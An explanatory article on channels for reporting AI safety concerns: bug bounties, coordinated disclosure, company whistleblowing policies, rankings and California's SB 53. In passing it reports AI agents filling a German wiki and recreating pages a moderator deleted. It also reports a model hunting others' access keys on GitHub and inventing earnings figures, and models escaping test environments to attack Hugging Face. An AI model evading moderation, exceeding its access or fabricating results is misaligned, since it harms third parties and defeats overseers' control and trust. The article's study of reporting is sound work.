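# Anonymous reporting of AI safety and security concerns by employees and researchers, and the role of bug-bounty portals

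## Who reports AI safety problems, and to whom

The first people to notice a danger in an artificial intelligence (AI) system are sometimes unable to fix it themselves. They may be engineers at the company that built the system, or outsiders who came across traces of it online. AI safety reporting means telling someone who can act on the danger. A report may concern a security flaw in a company's website, a chatbot that gives harmful advice, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing or running code) that breaks into another organisation's computers, or a manager who skips a promised test.

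AI companies inherited two ways of receiving reports of safety problems. The first is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which comes from software security. An outsider reports a weakness privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed time. Many companies add a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. The second is the internal reporting channel, which comes from corporate compliance departments. Staff use a hotline or web mailbox to raise concerns outside their normal line of management. Each works best for the kind of case it was created for, a hacker with a software bug or an employee with evidence of fraud, but AI produces many other cases.

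### Four kinds of reporter

Employees see the most, including test results, launch decisions and internal email. An employee who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger is a whistleblower. Under ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), an international standard for handling such reports, the word also covers contractors, suppliers and former staff, if they reasonably believe their report is true.

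Contractors and outside evaluators test models at a company's invitation, often with more access than the public has. In exchange for that access, they sign a contract. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes an exception in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for non-disclosure agreements that may prevent it from following its own disclosure practices.

Independent researchers have no contract and work from what they can learn from a product or the open internet. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that if a company's terms of service broadly ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, they can deter people from looking for flaws at all.

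Affected third parties had no part in building or testing the system and discover the problem because it affects them. In May 2026, OpenAI agents began filling DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, with messages to one another. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, a moderator started deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backup pages so they could continue. The independent researchers who made the episode public didn't find it until late August, about two months after the moderator first saw the evidence.

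### Four kinds of report

A software vulnerability is a weakness in ordinary code or configuration that an attacker can exploit. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes a case that was typical except for the use of an AI model. With help from Claude, the security startup Hacktron AI exploited a weakness in the software behind OpenAI's community forum. Login tokens from the forum also worked for ChatGPT and for GitHub, where OpenAI keeps private code. The researchers proved their access by proposing a code change and did not explore sensitive information. They reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty, and OpenAI fixed it.

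An AI flaw is any condition in an AI system that can lead to harm, whether or not it counts as a conventional security vulnerability. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) gives the example of racial bias in medical imaging. Jailbreaks, which make a model give help that its safeguards should block, are also AI flaws.

A misalignment incident is an event in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In one case described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), a model searched GitHub for other people's access keys and, when it still could not get the company earnings figures it was looking for, made them up.

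The last kind of report concerns people's misconduct or a commitment that the company has broken. One episode can lead to several kinds of report. The agents' actions on the German wiki were a misalignment incident. A complaint that OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks and did not tell the public would be about conduct, and would normally go to a different office.

The table gives the usual channel for each pairing. Practice varies between companies, and some cells show what people do because they have no better option.

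| Reporter | Software vulnerability | AI flaw | Misalignment incident | Misconduct or broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Internal security team | Product, research or safety team; then the hotline | Safety or alignment team | Manager, legal or compliance staff, or hotline; a public authority |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Contact at the client company | Evaluation report to the client; publication where the contract allows | Contact at the client company | Own employer; the client's hotline; a public authority |
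| Independent researcher | Vulnerability disclosure policy or bug bounty | A bounty, where one covers it; otherwise email or publication | Email to the developer, or publication | Public authority or the press |
| Affected third party | Company's security contact or national cybersecurity agency | Customer support or a feedback form | The developer, if the victim can identify it; a state portal for the gravest cases | Regulator, police or courts |

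Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes confidential reports of "critical safety incidents" through a state portal. Developers and any member of the public can submit reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

### How a company handles a vulnerability report

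The procedure is most settled for the cases in the top-left and middle-left cells of the table. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes it in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. When one company and one researcher are involved, the process runs as follows.

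1. The researcher sends a report. The company's vulnerability disclosure policy, its published rules for outsiders, gives the address or web form, the kinds of testing it allows, and the minimum content of a report, such as a summary of the weakness or a demonstration that it works.
2. The company acknowledges the report, within two or three business days if it follows the agencies' advice. They recommend keeping these reports away from customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.
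3. Analysts try to reproduce the weakness. A report that they cannot reproduce seldom gets further.
4. They rate its severity and pass it to the responsible engineers. Reproduction and rating together make up most of triage, the first sorting of reports.
5. Engineers develop a fix and, as good practice, let the researcher check it. They should also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.
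6. The company credits the researcher, if the researcher wants that, and pays if it runs a bounty.
7. Company and researcher publish the weakness and the remedy, on a date they have usually agreed between them.

An embargo keeps the finding private until publication so that the company can fix it. The agencies do not favour long embargoes, since an attacker may find the same weakness and every extra person who knows of it can leak it. An outside coordinator can step in when a researcher wants help with a company. One such coordinator, CERT/CC, plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to reach the company, unless it negotiates another date with the reporter, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

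Researchers also need some assurance that they will not be sued for reporting a problem. The agencies propose a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules. In their sample wording, the company treats such research as authorised and promises to make that known if someone else starts legal action.

### How a hotline handles a concern

Hotlines follow a different sequence, which ISO reduces to four steps: receive the report, assess it, address it, and conclude the case. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) shows what these steps look like at an AI company.

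OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of alleged misconduct within two business days. Staff then check for conflicts of interest and assign the case to a team such as compliance, employee relations or security. An investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and the appropriate manager, who decide the outcome and any discipline. The reporter should hear back within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as those involving retaliation, the company may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

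The two procedures leave reporters in very different positions, although they look alike on paper and both begin with a prompt acknowledgement. A researcher can rerun the attack to see whether the fix holds, and can publish if the company does nothing. An employee who has used the hotline is told as much of the outcome as privacy and legal obligations allow, has little means of checking it, and cannot press the company to act by setting a publication date.

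### Anonymous, confidential and pseudonymous reports

An anonymous report is one whose recipient does not know who sent it. With a confidential report the recipient does know, and promises to limit who else learns. ISO's definition of confidentiality allows disclosure without the reporter's consent where the law requires it, so the promise has a limit that the recipient does not control. (ISO also lists open reporting, in which the whistleblower makes no attempt to hide.)

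The author of a pseudonymous report uses a consistent invented name. The recipient can link one message to the next, ask questions, and learn over time whether this person is usually right, without knowing their legal name. ISO has no separate category for pseudonymous reports, although modern hotlines come close to allowing them. OpenAI's web mailbox lets compliance staff exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, and the company says it cannot access the metadata that would identify the sender. In practice, the case file serves as a pseudonym for that one case.

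Most bounty hunters who report through a bug-bounty portal are pseudonymous to the AI company but known in confidence to the portal. Companies such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne run these portals on behalf of the firms whose systems researchers test. The firm that receives the report may see only a username. The portal normally holds an email address, connection records and the researcher's past submissions, and it usually needs a real identity, bank details and often tax information before it pays anyone. Sanctions law is another reason to identify researchers. CISA and its partners want programmes open to all nationalities but accept that companies may be unable to work with people or groups under sanctions, and that rule is hard to apply to a username.

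Someone who does not want a bounty can reveal less about themselves. The agencies advise companies to consider accepting anonymous vulnerability reports. Longpre and Appel propose a system in which a researcher could report an AI flaw anonymously and stay in contact with the company while its staff reproduce and fix it.

### Where AI strains both models

The main weakness of vulnerability disclosure for AI flaws is that they are hard to reproduce. An ordinary bug usually appears every time the same input is given under the same conditions, but a language model's output varies between attempts. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer one time in ten, an analyst who tries it three times has a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of never seeing the problem, and would need 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Longpre and Appel therefore ask reporters to say how often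 the bad output appears across relevant prompts.

OpenAI's bounty for safety problems accepts reports of hostile text that hijacks an AI agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This threshold reduces noise for analysts, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that could still be useful to an attacker, because someone who can plant the same text on a thousand web pages doesn't need it to work half the time.

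Whether a flaw can be fixed may be as uncertain as whether it can be reproduced, so Transluce's disclosure process depends on the type of flaw. For security vulnerabilities in public systems, including universal jailbreaks (those that work across many harmful requests), Transluce generally tells the developer first and allows up to 60 days before publication. For behavioural flaws such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case, based partly on whether a specific fix exists. If the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, delaying publication doesn't help the developer fix it and leaves customers without a warning.

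The same flaw often appears in several companies' models because the models have similar designs or learned from similar data, but the seven steps above cover reporting to only one company. Longpre and Appel found that researchers who do report flaws often tell a single developer and don't inform the other affected companies.

Hotlines also have trouble with AI safety concerns because a dangerous decision may break no rule. Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reports that employees who signed an open letter in 2024 said many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An investigator looking for a breach can do little with a complaint that a lawful, properly approved launch is reckless. OpenAI handles such complaints through a separate process, which it expressly does not treat as a formal investigation. Compliance staff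 and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That is a sensible question, but they may find that senior people knew of the risk and went ahead.

Regulators' categories have similar gaps. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that an agent-filled wiki fits neither category cleanly. Later in September 2026, OpenAI set up a procedure specifically for misalignment incidents. Fried and Sabin write that any employee may use it to flag a suspected case to safety and alignment teams.

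### Three questions that divide opinion

Defenders and critics of each channel mostly disagree about three things.

According to Stanford HAI, AI flaw reports in 2025 usually disappeared into a developer's inbox or became public shaming on social media, and neither ensured a fix. In the Hacktron case, the bounty process worked as intended. But *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, states that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of models during tests and were told the tests had to go ahead quickly. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, among others. OpenAI says it takes all such concerns seriously and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised, but some of those researchers say the company disregarded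 them at first.

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. Someone who reports anonymously can still be identified if, for example, the report describes a meeting that only four people attended. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for a *verifiably* anonymous process, which suggests that they did not want to rely on an employer's word.

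SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety risks or legal violations, and so does OpenAI's own policy. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) nonetheless treats OpenAI's latest firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Independent researchers can't be fired, but they risk being sued or losing their accounts, and a safe harbour protects them only at companies that have chosen to offer one.

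## The case for reporting inside the company

AI companies want staff to bring safety concerns to them before going to anyone else. One reason is that a safety question can be hard to judge without knowing how the company built and tested the model. Suppose an employee reads that a new model gave detailed answers about growing a dangerous pathogen. How worrying that is depends on which version the testers used, whether they had switched off its safeguards, and what the company plans to release. Someone on the testing team could answer these questions in an afternoon, whereas a regulator might need weeks and a journalist might never find out. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI calls resolving safety concerns "a high context endeavor" and suggests that staff often do best to raise them in ordinary discussions during research, product development and launches.

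Companies also argue that early internal reports let them fix problems quickly. Engineers can retrain the model, add a filter or delay the launch before a flawed version reaches what may be millions of people. According to Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, many of the gravest risks could emerge while a company is still using a model internally, when hardly anyone but staff can notice them. The article compares a good internal channel to a pressure valve, because people who can get a problem fixed at work have less reason to take their concerns, and company documents, outside.

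Reports made outside the company can also leak sensitive information. A description of a gap in a safeguard helps attackers until engineers close the gap, and a description of a training method may help competitors for much longer. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it distinguished between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, and cited the technology's importance to US national security. The policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and the company's confidentiality agreements forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after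 ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The argument about secrecy is strong against posting test results online but weaker against sharing them with a government agency, which can keep them private. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its policy lets staff go to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company. A weakness of the argument about context is that the people who know most about a risky decision often made it. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring during tests reached people who could understand the problem, but the tests still went ahead.

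Most whistleblowers report internally first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff, gives figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In 75 per cent of successful SEC cases in 2021, the person had reported internally first, but so had 95 per cent of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The second figure is probably high partly because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Even so, a company that wants to hear concerns first is asking staff to take a risk, and its procedure has to be good enough to justify that risk.

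### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting hotline, in April 2024. It published its first Raising Concerns Policy that October, after a public row over its non-disclosure agreements. Insiders had complained that the agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before contacting regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such contact, according to Transformer.

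OpenAI's 2024 policy was three pages long and set no deadlines. The company promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but it referred concerns about a launch, a research plan or the company's general direction to the team in charge, so an employee who thought the launch team was being reckless could be referred to that same team.

The version of 12 January 2026 is 13 pages long and gives AI safety concerns a separate track.

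| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A breach of law or company policy, including an intentional breach of a policy on safe AI development, testing or use | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society |
| Where to raise it | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions; then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
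| Who handles it | An investigation team, often with HR | Compliance staff with subject experts |
| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a target | No stated time |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice that the review has ended; no stated time |
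| Where it can go next | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include unsafe or misleading output, weak monitoring, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing the most severe risks. To qualify for protection, reporters must reasonably believe that the concern needs more attention. They don't need to be certain, but they lose protection if they knowingly make a false report.

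The deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure, though OpenAI may also apply them to safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. In a survey for the 2026 index, OpenAI said it commits to acknowledging reports within seven days and giving updates within 30, without distinguishing misconduct reports from safety concerns. But an employee relying on the policy alone can't count on either deadline for a safety concern.

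OpenAI does not treat its review of a safety concern as a formal investigation, so no step in the safety track produces a finding about what a particular manager did.

One argument for internal reporting is that nobody is at fault in many safety disputes at a research company. Two competent teams may read the same test result differently, and engineers may speak more freely if nobody's job is at stake. OpenAI warns staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", and asks them to consider whether a decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate.

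Even the right people, properly informed, can make a dangerous decision. If an employee's complaint is that these people are taking too great a risk, the review may not address it. OpenAI acknowledges that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

### What would happen to a skipped test

An invented case illustrates how much depends on the choice of reporting track. On a Monday, an engineer at OpenAI learns that a model due for release in ten days has not been tested, as required, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A team tested an earlier version in the spring, and a manager decided that the earlier test was sufficient.

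The engineer first raises the missing test at a launch meeting, as the policy recommends. Managers have a duty to listen and to escalate issues promptly, but this manager replies that the earlier results still hold. That evening the engineer sends an anonymous report through the Integrity Line. OpenAI might not be able to investigate a vague allegation of misconduct, so the report names the model version, the missing test and the document that requires it.

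Compliance now has to classify the report, which fits both categories. OpenAI lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a policy on AI testing is misconduct. The classification depends on what the manager intended, which the engineer doesn't know and Compliance has not yet examined. The policy has no rule for deciding such cases.

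Suppose Compliance treats the engineer's concern as a misconduct case. The engineer should have an acknowledgement by Wednesday. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator reads the launch records, interviews the manager and tries to find out whether the manager knowingly broke a rule. The investigator then takes the findings to HR and the appropriate manager, who may impose discipline and consider changes to the process. If the update arrives on the thirtieth day, the model will have been on sale for almost three weeks.

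If Compliance treats it as a safety concern instead, its staff consult people who understand biological testing. They ask whether whoever approved the release had the authority and knew that the final version had not been given the test. If so, they may conclude that the company made a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved, and tell the engineer through the Integrity Line that the review is over. If not, they can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, any of which could press for the test or a delay.

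Neither procedure pauses the release in the meantime, so a quick fix depends on someone with enough power choosing to act within ten days. OpenAI's leadership may be able to overrule even the Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company remove that power.

The case becomes harder if the launch documents suggest to outsiders that the test took place. The institute's survey asked companies which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly cover. OpenAI selected four, including pressure to compromise safety standards. It did not select misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. The engineer could still report the documents as a breach of law or of some other company policy, but would have to work out which law or policy applied.

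OpenAI asks workers supplied by another firm to take misconduct concerns to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The skipped test involves an OpenAI manager, so a supplied worker could report it directly to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic would have less trouble classifying a skipped test, because it has a channel for this kind of problem. Its published policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a second, internal policy broadly covers breaches of law and company rules, but it has not published that policy.

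People can report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, according to AIWI. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when Anthropic published the policy in December 2025. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead. The policy is written mainly for employees and board members, though it also appears to include research partners and evaluation organisations.

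Under this arrangement, the people who handle reports understand the RSP, but they also have a stake in how well the company appears to follow it. Sending a complaint about one senior executive to another only partly solves this problem. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for anonymous two-way messages and for using an outside service provider, but none for a separate route for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee.

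Anthropic (2026) released a revised version to staff in February and posted it on 24 March 2026. The revision added reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about a possible breach. Asking is easier than making an accusation for someone who has noticed a missing test but isn't sure the rules require it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

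Some breaches of the RSP are minor. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed the results of its review of its first year under the policy. It had finished one set of model evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so testers would not have to rush.

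The change may have been sensible, but it shows the limit of a reporting channel tied to a voluntary policy, because the company can rewrite the rules that staff are supposed to check it against. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the RSP in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse what it calls a "walk-back" on earlier commitments to pause development. An employee who thinks Anthropic should have kept a commitment can argue for it internally, but can't report a breach of a rule that no longer exists.

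The institute also gave Anthropic no points on whether it acknowledges reports within seven days or gives feedback within three months. OpenAI received full marks on both, although its written deadlines cover only misconduct. So the engineer with the skipped test would have a clearer route at Anthropic, but a clearer timetable at OpenAI if the complaint counted as misconduct.

Anthropic has promised to check compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. AIWI considers it the first frontier AI company to make such a promise publicly, but Anthropic has not given details of what it measures. Anthropic informally shared some information about use of the channel in a review of the RSP with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It doesn't publish regular figures, so the public can't tell how many reports the channel receives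 each year, if any.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft

The other large developers disclose less. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and rated each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 criteria, including protection for contractors and the right to appeal. It took most of the criteria from international standards, including ISO's, and added some on AI. Each score runs from 0 to 10. The governance grade in the table comes from a separate panel of seven experts and also reflects the company's legal structure and how it has treated people who speak up.

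| Company | Published whistleblowing policy | Policy quality, out of 10 | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of the RSP only | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | No; Google's code of conduct describes channels | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | No; its code of conduct has a summary | 4.7 | D+ |
| SpaceXAI (graded as xAI) | No | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No; its code of ethics mentions rules | 0.5 | D- |
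| Mistral | No | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | F |

Google DeepMind relies on Google's code of conduct, which sets out reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and the wider workforce. Much of its score is based on what Google told the Future of Life Institute. It received full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when internal and official channels fail. Anthropic scored zero for this protection and OpenAI scored five. The protection is significant if Google's staff do have it, but outsiders can't read the policy's wording. When the institute published its previous index in December 2025, Google had given no reason for keeping the policy private.

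Meta makes a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to its personnel. It is also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, with the option of anonymity. All these reports will go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee's complaint about a decision by the Chief AI Officer would therefore go to that officer, among others. Meta was the only company to earn points for training staff in how the system works. But the institute thinks Meta undermined its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

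SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has said that employees may report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. That wording might not cover a skipped test, which makes a later accident more likely but poses no imminent threat. The company described its internal arrangements in the institute's previous survey but did not answer the 2026 one.

The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are unusually open about their internal reporting and publish annual whistleblowing statistics, though Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index. This weakens any claim that such figures are too sensitive to release. A total for a company as large as Microsoft would not show how it handles AI safety concerns, but a breakdown by subject could.

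The institute gives zero where it has no information, so a company with a low score may have rules but keep them private. OpenAI's score also appears to be wrong, because the company received zero for anonymous two-way communication even though its policy describes it. With full marks on this point, OpenAI's average would rise to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind's, so the order of the top three means very little.

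The companies' shared failures are more informative. None of the nine scored any points for tracking how well its system works, obtaining independent certification, or monitoring for retaliation for a full year after an investigation. Only Google received any credit for appeals, scoring five points out of ten.

### The campaign to publish policies, and its verdict on OpenAI

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, when OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published a whistleblowing policy. The campaign asks companies to publish their policies first and then to release regular results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower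 Center among the campaign's supporters.

They also include the Future of Life Institute. In its index, the institute marks companies down for the secrecy that the campaign opposes, and AIWI used data from an earlier index in its own assessment of OpenAI. Agreement between the institute and AIWI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign began. AIWI describes Anthropic as the first company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, though the campaign itself was a form of pressure. Publishing the policy lets lawyers and prospective employees look for restrictive terms before anyone needs the channel. Staff can also cite the policy if the company breaks it, although doing so is not necessarily illegal for the company.

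AIWI had assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy in detail and shared the assessment with the company's leadership. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led the work on ISO's whistleblowing standard, and a San Francisco employment lawyer. They objected that the Legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, controlled much of the process. They also found no commitment to keep people informed after they report a concern, and no sign of board-level accountability for the system.

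AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. The Compliance team now has the central role that Legal used to share, safety concerns have their own category, and people who report concerns have some idea of when they will hear back. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. OpenAI replied that it had already been revising the policy when the assessment arrived, so AIWI's advice may have had little to do with the improvements.

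Compliance manages the Integrity Line and oversees the reviews, but its independence remains a problem. AIWI could not establish how free it is from Legal, HR and senior executives. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that its whistleblowing function can investigate senior management and bring in outside experts without approval. The published policy provides only that someone will check for conflicts of interest and that the Audit Committee may be told of serious allegations. If the survey answer is accurate, OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by adding those powers to the policy.

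The two organisations also disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate channel for complaints against senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for having one, whereas AIWI found no commitment to a separate process for escalating such cases. The institute could draw on OpenAI's survey answers, which name a board member or committee as a possible recipient. AIWI's reading is closer to the published policy, which mentions the board's committees but doesn't explain how to contact them directly.

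AIWI also found no right of appeal. In the invented case, if Compliance concluded that the launch decision had involved the right people, the engineer could not require the board's Safety and Security Committee to review the matter. OpenAI might reasonably fear that its directors would have to review every lost technical argument. It could limit appeals to cases where a reporter identifies a specific safety requirement the company did not meet, and the missing test would qualify.

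Without published outcomes, it is difficult to know how much any of this matters in practice. The policy sets no performance measures and does not commit OpenAI to reporting on the system to staff, the board or the public. OpenAI might settle most safety concerns within days or close most of them without changing anything. Even a yearly count of safety concerns, including how many reached the Safety Advisory Group and how many led to a new test or a delayed launch, would help employees decide whether to use the channel.

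Other gaps are legal. AIWI found no binding language that would let an employee enforce the ban on retaliation where no statute protects them. OpenAI also does not rule out invoking lawyer-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could keep useful evidence from an employee who later sues. Only the appendix for the European Union requires a reporter's consent before OpenAI shares their identity beyond authorised staff. The 2024 version forbade staff everywhere from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The new version has no such sentence, though OpenAI does promise to respect requests for anonymity.

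AIWI called its assessment preliminary and acknowledged that OpenAI may already do some of these things without having written them down. It also pointed out that companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger systems. It advises staff at every frontier AI company to consult an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally.

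## The case for reporting to authorities and evaluators outside the company

When a company investigates complaints about its own safety decisions, the investigators work for the executives who want to launch the product. They may still investigate honestly, but a regulator does not have this conflict of interest. It can also compare practices across companies and, with the right legal powers, demand documents and penalise false answers.

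Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but not those who report a dangerous decision that breaks no rule. Advocates therefore want both a recipient outside the company and protection for people who report dangers that are still legal.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees publicly made the case for outside reporting in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than outsiders do, and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind.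 Six signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are among the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money that staff have already earned.
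2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories said that staff should remain free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and should use that process first once it does. A company that fears leaks could therefore reduce the risk by building a better channel. But the signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and an employee and an employer could easily disagree.

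### What SB 53 protects

California made part of this programme law in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and places extra duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Models trained since then have probably brought other companies under the law.

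The whistleblower chapter that the California Legislature passed gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or tampering with them, that leads to death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk
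- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that weight theft is on the list, so anyone who works on information security might qualify. But a court could instead limit the term to a small safety team. The institute guesses that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered employees.

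These employees may report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. But a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs therefore falls outside the definition.

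Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not use a contract or policy to prevent this. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, and members of Congress might not count as a "federal authority", a term the law does not define.

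Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. State law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI's objection that California's outside channels have no confidentiality requirements is therefore too broad, although there is a gap once a case moves past that review.

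Large developers must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports from covered employees. Anyone who uses it in good faith should receive a monthly update on the investigation and the company's actions. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Both duties go further than OpenAI's published policy.

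Good faith is enough to use the internal process, but an employee who wants to sue for retaliation under this chapter must have had reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI observes that someone could use the process properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the chapter.

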